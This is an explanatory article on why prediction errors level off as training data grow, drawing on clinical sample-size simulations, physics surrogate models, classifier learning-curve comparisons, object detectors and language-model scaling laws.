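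Both methods had large errors, even when the same method had generated the outcomes. In the first dataset, bagging's error on outcomes generated by bagging fell only from 7.69 points to 7.04 as the sample grew from 1,182 patients to 15,105. The error of random forests on outcomes generated by random forests fell from 6.23 to 5.24. Predicting zero risk for everyone would have given an average error between 6 and 7 points, because the average risk was in that range.

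Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Deaths were rare, so for most patients no tree predicted death and the predicted risk was exactly zero. The few inputs were all strong predictors, which makes the trees similar and limits the gain from averaging them. They also chose the tuning settings using only ten simulated datasets per scenario. They tried several standard remedies for rare outcomes, including resampling the patients and giving deaths more weight, but none improved all the performance measures at once.

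The way the outcomes were generated may be another reason. The bagging and random-forest risks came from trees grown on all 217,216 patients. These risks had a *c-statistic* of 0.96, meaning that a patient who died had a higher risk than one who survived in 96 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.86 for the logistic mechanism. The trees had probably fitted much of the chance variation in the original deaths, and a forest grown on 15,000 patients has too few branches to reproduce such a detailed function. Using the same algorithm to generate the outcomes and to fit the model therefore does not guarantee that the model class is correct at that sample size.

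The error of random forests also levelled off when main-effects logistic regression generated the outcomes. It was 3.26 points with 4,225 patients, 3.22 with 8,138 and 3.29 with 15,105. Since forests can approximate smooth functions closely, the voting rule or the tuning may have caused this plateau. A missed target, or even a flat learning curve, does not by itself prove that the model class is too narrow.

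In the heart-failure data, with 2,922 patients, spline regression predicted outcomes generated by a random forest better than a random forest did, scoring 9.51 points against 10.15 (lower is better). With 10,448 patients, both scored 9.35. Boosting did much better than the other tree methods. In the first dataset, it eventually met the 2-point and 1.5-point targets on outcomes generated by boosting, but it needed about 3.5 times the recommended sample to reach 1 point.

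Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues suggest choosing the sample size for boosting by putting a larger k into Riley's formula, as if fitting a regression with nonlinear terms and interactions. This accounts for the added estimation error of a more flexible model, but not for any approximation error that remains.

### Targets relative to the model's own best performance

Closed-form formulas cover only a few regression models, so several groups have written software that uses simulation to plan sample sizes. The R package *pmsims*, which Shamsutdinova and colleagues introduced in 2026, works with any model the user can supply code for. It generates artificial patients, fits the chosen model to samples of different sizes, and estimates the learning curve, using Gaussian process regression to decide which sizes to simulate next.

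The package can look for the smallest sample at which the average model meets the target. By default, it uses a stricter *assurance* criterion, under which at least 80 per cent of models trained on samples of that size must meet the target. This is useful because a real study produces only one training set, which may be unlucky.

The user sets the target by specifying the performance that the chosen model should reach with a very large sample and an acceptable shortfall from it. The package then adjusts the artificial data until the model reaches this large-sample performance. The target is therefore always attainable, but the calculation covers only estimation error, because any approximation error is already part of the large-sample performance.

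For example, suppose someone plans a main-effects logistic regression for the neutral outcomes, where its floor is about 2.3 points, and accepts a shortfall of 0.2. The target is then 2.5 points, and about 4,000 patients are enough to reach it on average. This calculation correctly shows when more patients stop helping this model, but it would not show that boosting reached 2.15 points with 15,105 patients, or that a correct model could in principle reach zero.

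Shamsutdinova and colleagues also applied several planning methods to three case studies, two of them based on the heart datasets above. For logistic regression, the recommended sample sizes ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients in the first case and from 1,000 to 15,000 in the other two. With a mis-specified model, the recommendations rose to 20,000 or more. On average, machine-learning models needed five to ten times as many patients as logistic regression. For a calibration slope of 0.90 with 80 per cent assurance, pmsims recommended 3,510, 4,198 and 1,439 patients for the three cases.

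The figure of 20,000 or more seems to rest largely on the simulations of Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. No study, however large, would solve the problem for targets below the floor, although the figure suggests that a large enough one would.

Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2025), in *A general sample size framework*, similarly define the ideal as the model that the chosen method would produce from an infinite sample. But in practice they generate outcomes from a *reference model* that the user specifies, and compare the fitted models with that. If the reference model is richer than the fitted one, the comparison includes approximation error.

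Their example is a model for complications in women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. The reference model was a main-effects logistic regression. When they refitted it to simulated samples, its mean absolute prediction error was 15 percentage points with 75 women and 5.1 with 456. The error of a random forest of shallow trees started lower, at 12 points, but fell only to 9.0.

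More data also made the forest's calibration worse. Its average calibration slope was 0.97 with 75 women, 1.53 with 335 and 1.63 with 456. Shallow trees give predictions close to the average risk. In the small samples, overfitting probably offset this by making the predictions more extreme. As the overfitting faded, the predictions became too close to the average. The forest's other measures improved with more data, so the calibration slope alone could mislead someone choosing a sample size.

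The choice of reference model determines what such a simulation can show. If a main-effects logistic regression generates the outcomes, a main-effects logistic regression fitted to them cannot have a floor. Riley and colleagues recommend trying several plausible reference models, but the four in their worked example differ only in how strongly the inputs predict the outcome, not in the shape of the relationship. They also suggest adding nonlinear terms and interactions where earlier studies found evidence of them. A planner worried about mis-specification would need at least one reference model with such terms.

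### Forces between atoms

In the clinical simulations, chance made it hard to see an error floor without knowing the true risks. Many physics calculations have almost no noise, because repeating one with the same inputs gives the same answer. If the inputs fully determine the answer, any error that remains as training data grows must come from the model or its training.

Materials scientists use quantum-mechanical calculations to find the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. These calculations are too slow for large simulations, so scientists train a faster *surrogate model* on a set of results. A surrogate that predicts energies and forces from atomic positions is called an *interatomic potential*. More flexible potentials can be more accurate, but they take longer to run, and a simulation may need the forces millions of times. Scientists therefore often choose a mis-specified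 model on purpose, giving up some accuracy for speed.

Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, explain why ordinary Bayesian error bars fail here. The error bar on a prediction combines the noise, which is almost zero, with the width of the posterior, which shrinks as data accumulate even when the model class is mis-specified. With enough data, the error bars therefore shrink to almost zero, while the actual errors stay as large as the approximation error.

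Scientists usually want quantities that combine several predictions, such as the energy needed to create a defect in a crystal. This is the difference between the energies of two very similar arrangements of atoms, so the errors in the two predictions largely cancel. An uncertainty about the parameters accounts for this cancellation, because one can repeat the whole simulation with different plausible parameter values and see how much the result changes. If one instead estimated the typical error from the misfit and attached it to every prediction, treating the errors as independent would make the uncertainty far too large.

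Swinburne and Perez get such an uncertainty by finding, for each training point, the parameter values that fit that point exactly. Among these, they choose the values with the lowest error on the whole training set. The chosen values form a cloud around the best fit. Swinburne and Perez then draw parameter values evenly from the smallest box that contains the cloud.

In the parabola example, the best line through noise-free data from y = x² on [−1, 1] is flat at 1/3. The line with the lowest overall error that matches the curve exactly at x = 1 is 0.5 + 0.5x, and the one that matches it at x = 0 is flat at zero. Repeating this for every x gives a box with intercepts from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. The lines in this box form a band that covers 0 to 0.5 at x = 0 and −0.5 to 1 at x = 1, and the true curve lies inside it everywhere. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior shrinks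 to the flat line at 1/3, but the band keeps its width.

They tested the method on tungsten, a candidate material for fusion reactors, using a potential with 1,596 parameters. The data came from 10,000 arrangements of 2 to 32 atoms, generated to be as varied as possible. The share of test values outside the predicted range fell from 2 per cent with 0.06 training values per parameter to 0.2 per cent with 33. The method overestimated the average size of the errors by 23 per cent. In another test, on an alloy of four metals, it slightly underestimated the largest errors.

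These results are indirect evidence that the error has a floor. The largest training set had 129,853 values for 1,596 parameters, or 81 per parameter. If the misfit acts like random noise, the estimation error should be about 1,596/129,853 of the approximation error, or 1.2 per cent. The real share is probably higher, because forces within the same arrangement of atoms are correlated. Still, adding more calculations of the same kind, however many, would probably leave most of the remaining error.

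In *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025) then checked quantities that were not in the training data. They drew 500 potentials from the box for tungsten, computed each property with all of them, and compared the results with direct quantum calculations. For 13 crystal structures, the range of the 500 results always contained the quantum value for the energy, the volume and the stiffness. The typical spread was close to the actual error for energy and stiffness, about twice the error for volume, and about four times the error for the energies of crystal surfaces.

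One of the larger errors was in the energy barrier that an atom must cross to jump into a neighbouring empty site, which the best-fitting potential overestimated by about 0.5 electronvolts. Jump rates depend exponentially on this barrier, so at 1,000 kelvin this error would slow the predicted movement of atoms by a factor of about 300. The range of barriers predicted by the 500 potentials included the correct value, but an ordinary posterior based on so much data would have been far too narrow.

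They also tried the method on MACE-MPA-0, a large neural network meant to work for most of the periodic table. They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear correction to its energy predictions, using 256 numbers that the network computes for each atom. Only about 1 per cent of the test energies fell outside the predicted range. This preliminary test concerns the errors that a linear correction cannot remove. It does not show how much retraining the whole network on more data would reduce the errors.

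Perez and colleagues expect mis-specification to dominate when the data contain almost no noise, no choice of parameters fits all the data, and there are many more training values than parameters. These conditions are common for the simpler and faster potentials. They do not hold for most clinical models, where the noise is large and estimation error often matters too.

### Particle collisions

Particle physicists train surrogates for a similar reason. To predict how often a collision produces a particular set of particles moving in particular directions, they need a number called the squared *amplitude*, which can be very slow to compute. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict this number for 11 kinds of collision. They varied the number of training examples from 10 to about a million, the number of network parameters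 from 100 to a million, and the amount of computation used in training.

Their main example is a collision that produces a Higgs boson and two top quarks. An earlier study of this process found that its networks stopped improving once the training set was large enough, although traditional interpolation methods kept getting better. Bahl and colleagues traced this plateau, which had looked like a limit of neural networks, to insufficient training. The earlier study had stopped after 100 passes through the data, or about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations for the largest training sets. When Bahl's group trained for longer on the same kind of data, the error kept falling.

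The apparent floor was therefore what Bottou and Bousquet call optimisation error. On a plot of error against the number of examples, it looks just like approximation error, but the remedy is to train for longer rather than to change the model class. With only 100 or 10,000 examples, by contrast, extra computation soon stopped helping because the networks had learned what they could from the data.

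Bahl and colleagues then trained every network for 10,000 passes through the data and fitted the formula (D_c/D)^α + K to the mean squared error, where D is the number of examples and K is the error floor. Only the smallest network, with 100 parameters, had a visible floor. The table gives the errors implied by their fitted values.

| Training examples | Network with 100 parameters | Network with 10,000 parameters |
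|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 0.0008 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.00000003 |

Beyond about 6,300 examples, the floor makes up more than half of the small network's error. More data then help very little, while a larger network can lower the error by a factor of thousands. Since the data have almost no noise and all the networks trained for the same number of passes, the floor is most likely approximation error. A small network may also be harder to train well, which could account for part of the floor.

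For the larger networks, the estimated floor was indistinguishable from zero. Their approximation error was too small to matter with up to a million examples, although they may not be able to represent the amplitude exactly. Going beyond 10,000 parameters brought only modest gains, and the number of examples became the main limit.

The error also fell faster than theory requires. Suppose a network fits a straight piece around each training example, and the amplitude depends on d independent variables. The distance between neighbouring examples then shrinks as D^(−1/d). The error of a straight piece grows with the square of this distance, so the mean squared error falls at least as fast as D^(−4/d). The main example has five variables, which gives an exponent of 0.8, but the measured exponents were between 1.7 and 1.9, presumably because networks can also fit curved pieces. For noisy data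 from a function with five inputs and two derivatives, the theory of growing classes gives an exponent of only 4/9.

Collisions with more outgoing particles involved more variables, and learning was slower. The exceptions were collisions with only two outgoing particles, where learning was slower than expected. Bahl and colleagues suspect this is because the amplitude changes very sharply at some angles, where straight pieces fit it badly.

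Such regular curves make it possible to predict how much data a target error requires. For a collision that produces two photons and two gluons, Bahl and colleagues trained networks on 100 and 320 examples and obtained errors of 0.123 and 0.042. They extended the line through these two points to predict that an error of 0.001 would require about 17,000 examples, and they confirmed this in the full experiment.

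This shortcut works only if the error does not reach a floor in the range of interest, because small trial runs can show how fast the error is falling but not where it will stop. For the 100-parameter network in the main example, the floor of 0.0008 has no visible effect at 100 and 320 examples, where the fitted errors are about 1.0 and 0.13. Extending the line through those two points to a million examples would predict an error thousands of times too low.

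### What depends on the chosen truth

In the clinical simulations, the floor depends on the mechanism the researchers chose to generate outcomes. With the same patients and inputs, the main-effects model had a floor of about 1.7 points when boosting generated the outcomes and about 2.3 under the neutral mechanism. Nobody knows which mechanism better matches real patient deaths. A model fitted to real data can also miss part of the true relationship or pick up chance patterns, as the tree methods probably did. Both datasets concern heart disease and have few inputs, all strong predictors, so the figures may not apply to records with hundreds of weak predictors.

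The simulations also have no missing inputs, because the outcomes depend only on variables in the dataset. In a hospital, unrecorded factors, such as how long a patient waited before calling an ambulance, would raise the noise floor.

The physics experiments measure approximation error more directly, but under unusually good conditions. The inputs are complete, the answers are almost exact, and the researchers can compute more examples wherever they like. Errors of one part in a million would be undetectable in clinical data. The answers treated as the truth also come from another calculation. The quantum method used for tungsten is an approximation, so even a surrogate that matched it perfectly would reproduce its mistakes about real tungsten.

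## Learning curves measured on real data

With real data, the true relationship is unknown, so researchers cannot subtract the noise floor from the measured error as they did in the simulations. Much of the useful evidence comes instead from comparing the learning curves of several methods trained on the same examples. A method with strong assumptions often has lower error than a method with weaker ones on small training sets and higher error on large ones, so their curves cross.

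### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, explained such a crossing for two classifiers, naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes counts how often each input takes each value within each class, and combines these frequencies as if the inputs were independent within a class. Logistic regression fits the weights that best predict the class, without modeling the inputs. With yes-or-no inputs, both methods predict from the sign of a weighted sum, so they share the same set of possible linear rules and differ only in how they select one.

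Naive Bayes learns quickly because it estimates each probability separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, so many estimates can be accurate at once. By a standard bound, about 1,800 examples per class are enough to estimate all 200 probabilities for 100 inputs to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and about 2,700 are enough for 10,000 inputs. Logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs.

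Small errors in thousands of probabilities could still add up to a wrong prediction. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that the weighted sum is usually far from zero, which is plausible when a good share of the inputs carry information about the class. Under that assumption, the number of examples naive Bayes needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

Naive Bayes settles at a higher error rate than logistic regression when its independence assumption is false. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. One test is right 75 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, their mistakes are independent, and someone has entered the second test's result in two columns of the dataset. Naive Bayes counts the two columns as separate evidence and gives each a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so together they outweigh the better test's 1.10. Whenever the tests disagree,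 naive Bayes follows the worse one, and its error rate settles at 30 per cent. Logistic regression can divide the 0.85 between the two columns, so it follows the better test and settles at 25 per cent, the noise floor.

Naive Bayes can also represent the better linear rule. It learned a different one because it fits the joint distribution of inputs and classes, and it cannot represent two columns that always agree. Among the distributions it can represent, the one that best fits this joint distribution is not the one that gives the fewest errors.

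Ng and Jordan prove that logistic regression's limiting error is never higher than that of naive Bayes, but their proof is for a version that minimises the number of training errors. Ordinary logistic regression minimises log loss, a surrogate for that number, which can lead to a poor linear rule, as in the constructed problems with surrogate losses. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the method most people use.

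In 1975, Bradley Efron made a similar comparison and found a much smaller difference in how quickly the two methods learned. His counterpart to naive Bayes allowed the inputs to be correlated, and estimating those correlations takes at least roughly as many examples as there are inputs. So naive Bayes learns quickly because it assumes the inputs are independent, but the same assumption raises the error it approaches as the training data grows.

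Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets from a public repository, eight with continuous inputs and seven with discrete ones, and averaged each curve over 1,000 random splits into training and test data. Naive Bayes usually did better at first, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it. In a few cases, mostly on particularly small datasets, logistic regression never caught up. They presume these curves ended too early, which is reasonable, though the data can't confirm it.

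### Logistic regression and decision trees

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, ran a larger comparison on 36 two-class datasets, including census records, spam emails and images of letters. The largest training set had 1.2 million examples. For each dataset, they trained every method on the same samples of increasing size and averaged the results over ten repetitions. They measured accuracy and the c-statistic, also called the *area under the curve* (AUC). The tree methods were single decision trees and averages of ten trees.

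| Outcome | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Trees ahead at every size | 9 |
| Trees ahead only on larger training sets | 11 |
| Logistic regression ahead at every size | 5 |
| Logistic regression ahead only on larger training sets | 4 |
| No clear difference | 6 |
| Depends on the measure | 1 |

The 11 datasets in the second row fit the usual expectation that a more flexible class needs more data but ends up ahead. The four datasets in the fourth row are exceptions, so the simpler model does not always have the early advantage.

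Noise explains much of the pattern. Perlich and colleagues set aside three datasets on which every method was nearly perfect and split the rest by the best AUC that any method reached. When that AUC was 0.85 or more, trees were more accurate on the largest training set in all but two cases. When it was 0.8 or less, logistic regression was more accurate on six datasets and trees on two. This is the trade-off from the general theorems, where extra coefficients start to help at a sample size proportional to the noise variance. One of the two noisy datasets on which trees did better was the largest in the study, a set of patent records, and its curves crossed only after 100,000 examples.

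Logistic regression's AUC had levelled off, or was clearly about to, on virtually every dataset, while the trees' AUC was almost always still rising. Levelling off alone is not a sign of mis-specification, because a correct class with a fixed number of coefficients does it too. But where trees eventually did better with the same inputs, logistic regression's error must have levelled off above the noise floor. One of these tasks was to decide from 16 measurements of a letter's image whether the letter was a vowel. Logistic regression stopped improving early and the trees became far more accurate, probably because A, E, I, O and U have no common shape that a single weighted sum could pick out.

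These crossings make many published comparisons hard to interpret. By picking the training size that most favours trees on each dataset, someone could report that trees were more accurate on 22 of the 36 datasets and less accurate on only one. Picking the sizes that most favour logistic regression would instead give trees 8 wins and 14 losses. An earlier study found logistic regression better on average over 32 datasets, but its training sets averaged only about 900 examples, while the full training sets here had a median of 12,800.

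The same problem affects anyone who picks a method in a small pilot study and then collects more data for it. *LCDB 1.1*, the database of learning curves, includes a test of *successive halving*, a popular shortcut that trains all the candidates on a small sample, drops the worst, and repeats with more data. The shortcut almost always found the best or second-best of five methods whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often when the curves crossed frequently.

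Perlich and colleagues also combined the two methods on one dataset, Californian house prices, by giving the trees logistic regression's predicted probability as an extra input. The combined model matched the better method at each training size and beat both around the point where their learning curves crossed.

### Templates for finding objects in photographs

In the early 2010s, many researchers hoped that simple models and very large datasets would be enough for *object detection*, in which a computer finds every bus or face in a photograph and draws a box around it. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues tested this hope in *Do We Need More Training Data?* (2015), work that first appeared in 2012. For 11 kinds of object, they collected 81,075 training examples, compared with 6,167 in PASCAL, the standard benchmark. They collected photographs in the same way as PASCAL. A person who compared pairs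 of horse pictures from the two collections preferred the new ones 51 per cent of the time, so the extra data seem to have been of similar quality.

The detectors used *HOG features*, which record the directions of the edges in each small patch of an image. A *template* assigns a weight to each feature, and the detector slides it across the image looking for high scores. A single template can't match a bus from both the front and the side, so a detector uses a *mixture* of several templates and takes the highest score. The measure was *average precision*, which rises as a detector finds more of the objects and falls as it raises more false alarms, with a maximum of 100 per cent.

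At first, some detectors got worse with more training data because standard software kept the strength of the penalty on large weights fixed. As the number of examples of the object grew, the penalty had less effect and the detectors overfitted. Choosing the penalty setting by cross-validation for each training size removed the decline. Someone who saw only the original curve could easily have blamed the data or the model class.

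Even after this correction, a single face template trained only on frontal faces did better than one trained on faces from all angles. On the full training set, the template trained on all the faces had a lower training loss (a hinge loss of 1.29, against 3.48) but made 900 classification errors, against 470 for the frontal template. The hinge loss grows without limit for badly misclassified examples, so faces in profile distorted the template trained on all the faces. The same conflict between training loss and classification error causes the dipping in the constructed problems.

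After dealing with both problems, Zhu and colleagues trained mixtures of up to 16 templates. Performance nearly levelled off at around 10 templates and 100 examples of the object per template. On a logarithmic scale the curves still rose roughly linearly, but so slowly that motorbikes, the fastest-improving category, would have needed about 10¹² examples to reach 95 per cent.

They then compared the mixtures with *part models*, which build an object from smaller templates, such as a wheel or a window, that can move relative to each other. A part model is mathematically a mixture of about 10²⁰ whole-object templates, one for each arrangement of the parts. The whole-object templates share the same few parts, so a wheel seen in one photograph helps the model recognise wheels in every arrangement. Zhu and colleagues also built a restricted version that shares parts but allows only the arrangements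 found in the training images.

| Detector | Buses | Faces | Faces, with labelled landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of separate templates | 56% | 76% | – |
| Shared parts, arrangements seen in training | 64% | 78.5% | 85% |
| Shared parts, any arrangement | 63% | 79% | 91% |

All of these detectors used the same features and the same test photographs, so they faced the same noise floor. A part model found buses with 64 per cent average precision, so the features must contain enough information for at least that score, and noise cannot explain why the separate templates stayed at 56 per cent. The last column is weaker evidence, because people had marked facial landmarks in the training images, which gave those models extra information. With that help, the best part model needed fewer than 200 faces to reach 91 per cent, while extrapolation suggests that separate templates would need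 about 10¹⁰.

A mixture with enough templates could in principle imitate a part model. If the number of templates is fixed, the shortfall is approximation error. If the number can grow, the shortfall becomes estimation error, because each new template needs its own examples and most arrangements are rare. Part models avoid this trade-off by sharing parts, so they need fewer examples for each new shape. This was the useful change, rather than an increase in the size of the class. Part models also levelled off, but at a higher score.

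Deep networks have since replaced these detectors. In 2014, Ross Girshick and others replaced the edge features with features that a deep network had learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and average precision on the 2010 PASCAL test rose from 33 per cent for a part model to 54. In 2017, Chen Sun and others at Google trained image networks on 300 million photographs. Performance kept rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, and larger networks gained more from the additional data. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' conjecture that the largest gains would come from better representations and from learning methods that use large datasets efficiently. But they don't isolate the effect of the model class, because the move to deep networks also changed the inputs and the amount of data.

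### Sixteen health datasets

For medical records, the gap between simple and flexible models is often much smaller. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, measured learning curves on 16 datasets of 70,000 to a million patients each. They compared logistic regression, random forests, a small neural network and XGBoost, a popular form of boosting, mostly with default settings. For each method, they looked for the sample size at which its AUC came within 0.02 of its AUC on the full dataset.

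The median number of patients needed was 696 for logistic regression, 3,404 for random forests, 9,960 for XGBoost and 12,298 for the neural network. Logistic regression needed an average of about 11 patients with the less common outcome per input, close to the old rule of thumb of ten events per variable. The other methods needed 205 to 342.

These figures are relative to each method's own best performance, like the default targets in pmsims, so they measure only estimation error. The table shows four of the datasets.

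| Dataset | Logistic regression: full-data AUC | Patients to come within 0.02 | XGBoost: full-data AUC | Patients to come within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, 2022 | 0.809 | 6,768 | 0.815 | 30,534 |
| Diabetes130 | 0.654 | 1,822 | 0.662 | 9,623 |
| Breast tumour | 0.682 | 558 | 0.777 | 19,668 |
| Cholesterol | 0.669 | 1,368 | 0.736 | 65,556 |

On the breast tumour data, logistic regression improves little after 558 patients, but collecting more data is still worthwhile because XGBoost, which needs more patients, can improve the score by almost 0.1. On the 2022 heart disease data, switching to XGBoost would improve the score by only 0.006 and would require tens of thousands of patients.

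Across all 16 datasets, XGBoost's AUC was on average 0.028 higher than logistic regression's, but that average probably overstates the advantage in real records. Eight of the datasets are artificial enlargements of smaller real ones, produced by a statistical model, so the gap on them depends partly on what sort of relationships that model can produce. Seven of the 16 have exactly a million patients, which suggests that they are among the artificial ones. These seven include two of the three datasets where XGBoost's advantage exceeded 0.05, and the third is the breast tumour dataset. Outside those seven and the breast tumour dataset, the advantage was never more than 0.022.

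Silvey and Liu also fitted formulas that predict the required sample size from features of a dataset, such as how rare the outcome is. For XGBoost, random forests and the neural network, a large gap between XGBoost and logistic regression multiplied the predicted size by 3 to 12. This makes sense because a flexible model needs data to learn the structure that gives it its advantage. There were only 16 datasets, with three in the "large gap" group, so I don't expect these factors to be precise.

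### Curves with the wrong shape

Most of these studies looked at where curves level off. *LCDB 1.1* examines their shape, using 32 learning methods, 265 datasets and training sizes that increase by about 9 per cent at each step. It calls a curve *ill-behaved* if the error rises significantly somewhere, or if the curve is not *convex*, meaning that improvement speeds up as data are added instead of slowing down.

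Random variation could easily produce a small rise among so many training sizes, so the test uses 25 repetitions at each size and corrects for the number of comparisons. A curve that runs to about 10,000 examples has 75 sizes and therefore 2,775 pairs to compare, so a rise counts only if its p-value is below about 0.00002. Even so, about 15 per cent of the curves were ill-behaved, nearly twice the proportion found in an earlier version of the database with fewer training sizes.

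| Method | Ill-behaved curves |
|---|---|
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1.5% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 24.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a standard neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 45.7% |
| TabNet (a deep network for tables) | 74.3% |

It is tempting to read this table as a ranking by mis-specification, since CatBoost is flexible and naive Bayes makes strong assumptions. The rest of the table does not support that reading. Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that the inputs are independent and normally distributed within each class. Linear discriminant analysis allows correlations but assumes they are the same in every class. Quadratic discriminant analysis drops both restrictions, so its model class contains the other two, and yet its rate is the highest of the three. (The database's creators left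 this method out of their main analysis because they could not reproduce some of its curves exactly.)

Logistic regression is a more direct counterexample. It is probably mis-specified on most of these datasets, but its rate of 5.3 per cent is barely above the 5 per cent that the creators allow for false alarms. The straight line fitted to a parabola would pass both tests, because its error falls smoothly to its floor.

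Even a correctly specified model can have a learning curve that is not monotone or not convex. Linear discriminant analysis, for instance, has the same overfitting peak as correctly specified regressions. A plateau followed by a sudden improvement makes a curve non-convex, and in the solved models, the curve of a Gaussian process that matched the truth exactly could have several such plateaus.

For neural networks, the training procedure seems to explain many of the odd shapes. Rescaling every input to the same mean and spread removed most of them from the multilayer perceptron's curves. The network's first layer can undo any such rescaling, so rescaling affects how easily training finds a function, but not which functions the network can represent. Some of the perceptron's peaks came from the way the training set divided into batches. TabNet did well on large training sets, and the creators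 suspect that its default settings do not suit small ones. They did not tune any of the methods, so the rates reflect the software's default settings as much as the methods.

About 7 per cent of the curves dipped, meaning that the error was significantly higher with the largest training set than with some smaller one. These included curves for the *nearest centroid* classifier, which assigns each case to the class with the closest average and had previously dipped only in constructed examples. Some of these dips may be peaks, after which the error would fall again with more data. On one dataset, even combinations of many decision trees dipped severely, and nobody has explained why.

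### Attributing a plateau

When a second method does better on the same inputs and test cases, its score shows the minimum that is achievable despite noise. XGBoost reaches an AUC of 0.777 on the breast tumour data, so noise cannot explain why logistic regression stops at 0.682. The gap between logistic regression and the best possible prediction could be larger, because XGBoost may also fall short of it.

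Similar final scores across methods do not show that their model classes are well specified. On the Diabetes130 data, all four methods finished between 0.654 and 0.662. The inputs may not contain enough information to score much higher, or all four methods may have missed the same complicated pattern. Three of the four are flexible, so they probably did not miss a simple curve or interaction, but Zhu and colleagues' templates also seemed near their limit until someone tried sharing parts between them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence other than learning curves, such as repeated measurements of the same outcome.

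Finding a model that performs better also doesn't explain why the worse one fell short. The worse model's class may be too narrow, as with logistic regression and the vowels. It may have minimised the wrong loss, as with the face template, or trained for too short a time, as with the early networks for particle collisions. Only the first problem requires a richer class, and more data of the same kind might not fix any of the three.

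## Scaling laws of neural networks: fixed size and growing size

Developers of large language models spend more than most people on choosing between more data and a larger model. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss is the log loss on the token that actually follows, averaged over text it did not train on, and is measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. The number of parameters N measures the model's capacity, and the number of training tokens D measures the amount of data.

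In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They summarised the results with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E, A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the measured losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the group built on the strength of these experiments.

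### The three terms

The formula looks like the split of prediction error into three parts. E would be the noise floor, A/N^a the approximation error of a network with N parameters, and B/D^b the estimation error. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, calls the matching terms of a closely related law irreducible error, approximation error and estimation error. If N is fixed and D grows without limit, only B/D^b disappears, so the error cannot fall below E + A/N^a.

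The last term, B/D^b, is the least accurately named, because it includes optimisation error as well as estimation error. Hoffmann's models read their training text roughly once, so a run with more tokens also had more training steps. The size of the term also suggests that it includes more than estimation error. For a correct model with N parameters, the large-sample theory gives an estimation error of N/(2D), which is 0.025 nats for a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, while the fitted term is around 0.4. The theory also predicts that the error falls as 1/D, but the fitted exponent b is only about 0.3 to 0.4. Networks this large, trained this briefly, are probably far from the conditions under which the theory holds. A small model trained for long enough might get closer to those conditions, and would then approach its floor faster than the fitted law predicts.

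### One billion parameters and unlimited text

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and others recovered many of the data points from one of the original figures and found that the published constants did not fit them well, because the software that originally fitted the formula had stopped too early. Their refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658.

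With either set of constants, the approximation error of a billion-parameter model is about 0.36 nats. In the geometric average, such a model gives the true next token 70 per cent of the probability that a model with loss E would give it. More training text cannot reduce this error. The table shows the gains that more text can bring.

| Training tokens | Original constants: loss | Gain over the row above | Corrected constants: loss | Gain over the row above |
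|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.28 | – | 3.24 | – |
| 10 billion | 2.69 | 0.59 | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 100 billion | 2.39 | 0.31 | 2.37 | 0.26 |
| 1 trillion | 2.22 | 0.16 | 2.26 | 0.11 |
| 10 trillion | 2.14 | 0.09 | 2.21 | 0.05 |
| no limit | 2.04 | 0.09 | 2.17 | 0.04 |

Each tenfold increase in tokens removes 48 per cent of the remaining data term with the original constants and 57 per cent with the corrected ones. The two fits differ little within the range of the experiments but support different choices beyond it. With the original constants, unlimited further text would lower the loss of a billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens by 0.18 nats, and using a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same tokens, would lower it by 0.19. With the corrected constants, the reductions are about 0.09 and 0.20, so the larger model would lower the loss more than twice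 as much as unlimited text would.

These are calculations from a formula, and the last rows extend well past 500 billion tokens, the most that any model in the grid was trained on.

### Small models trained for a long time

*Pythia* is a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, along with saved copies from many points in training. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) plot the models' loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The small models' loss levels off as training continues, while the 12-billion-parameter model's loss keeps falling. Since all the models were trained on the same text and given the same test, noise cannot explain why the small ones stopped improving where they did.

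The corrected constants give rough estimates for the Pythia models, although they come from different text and a different training procedure. At 300 billion tokens, the approximation error would be 0.90 nats for the smallest model and 0.15 for the largest. The data term would be 0.13 nats for both.

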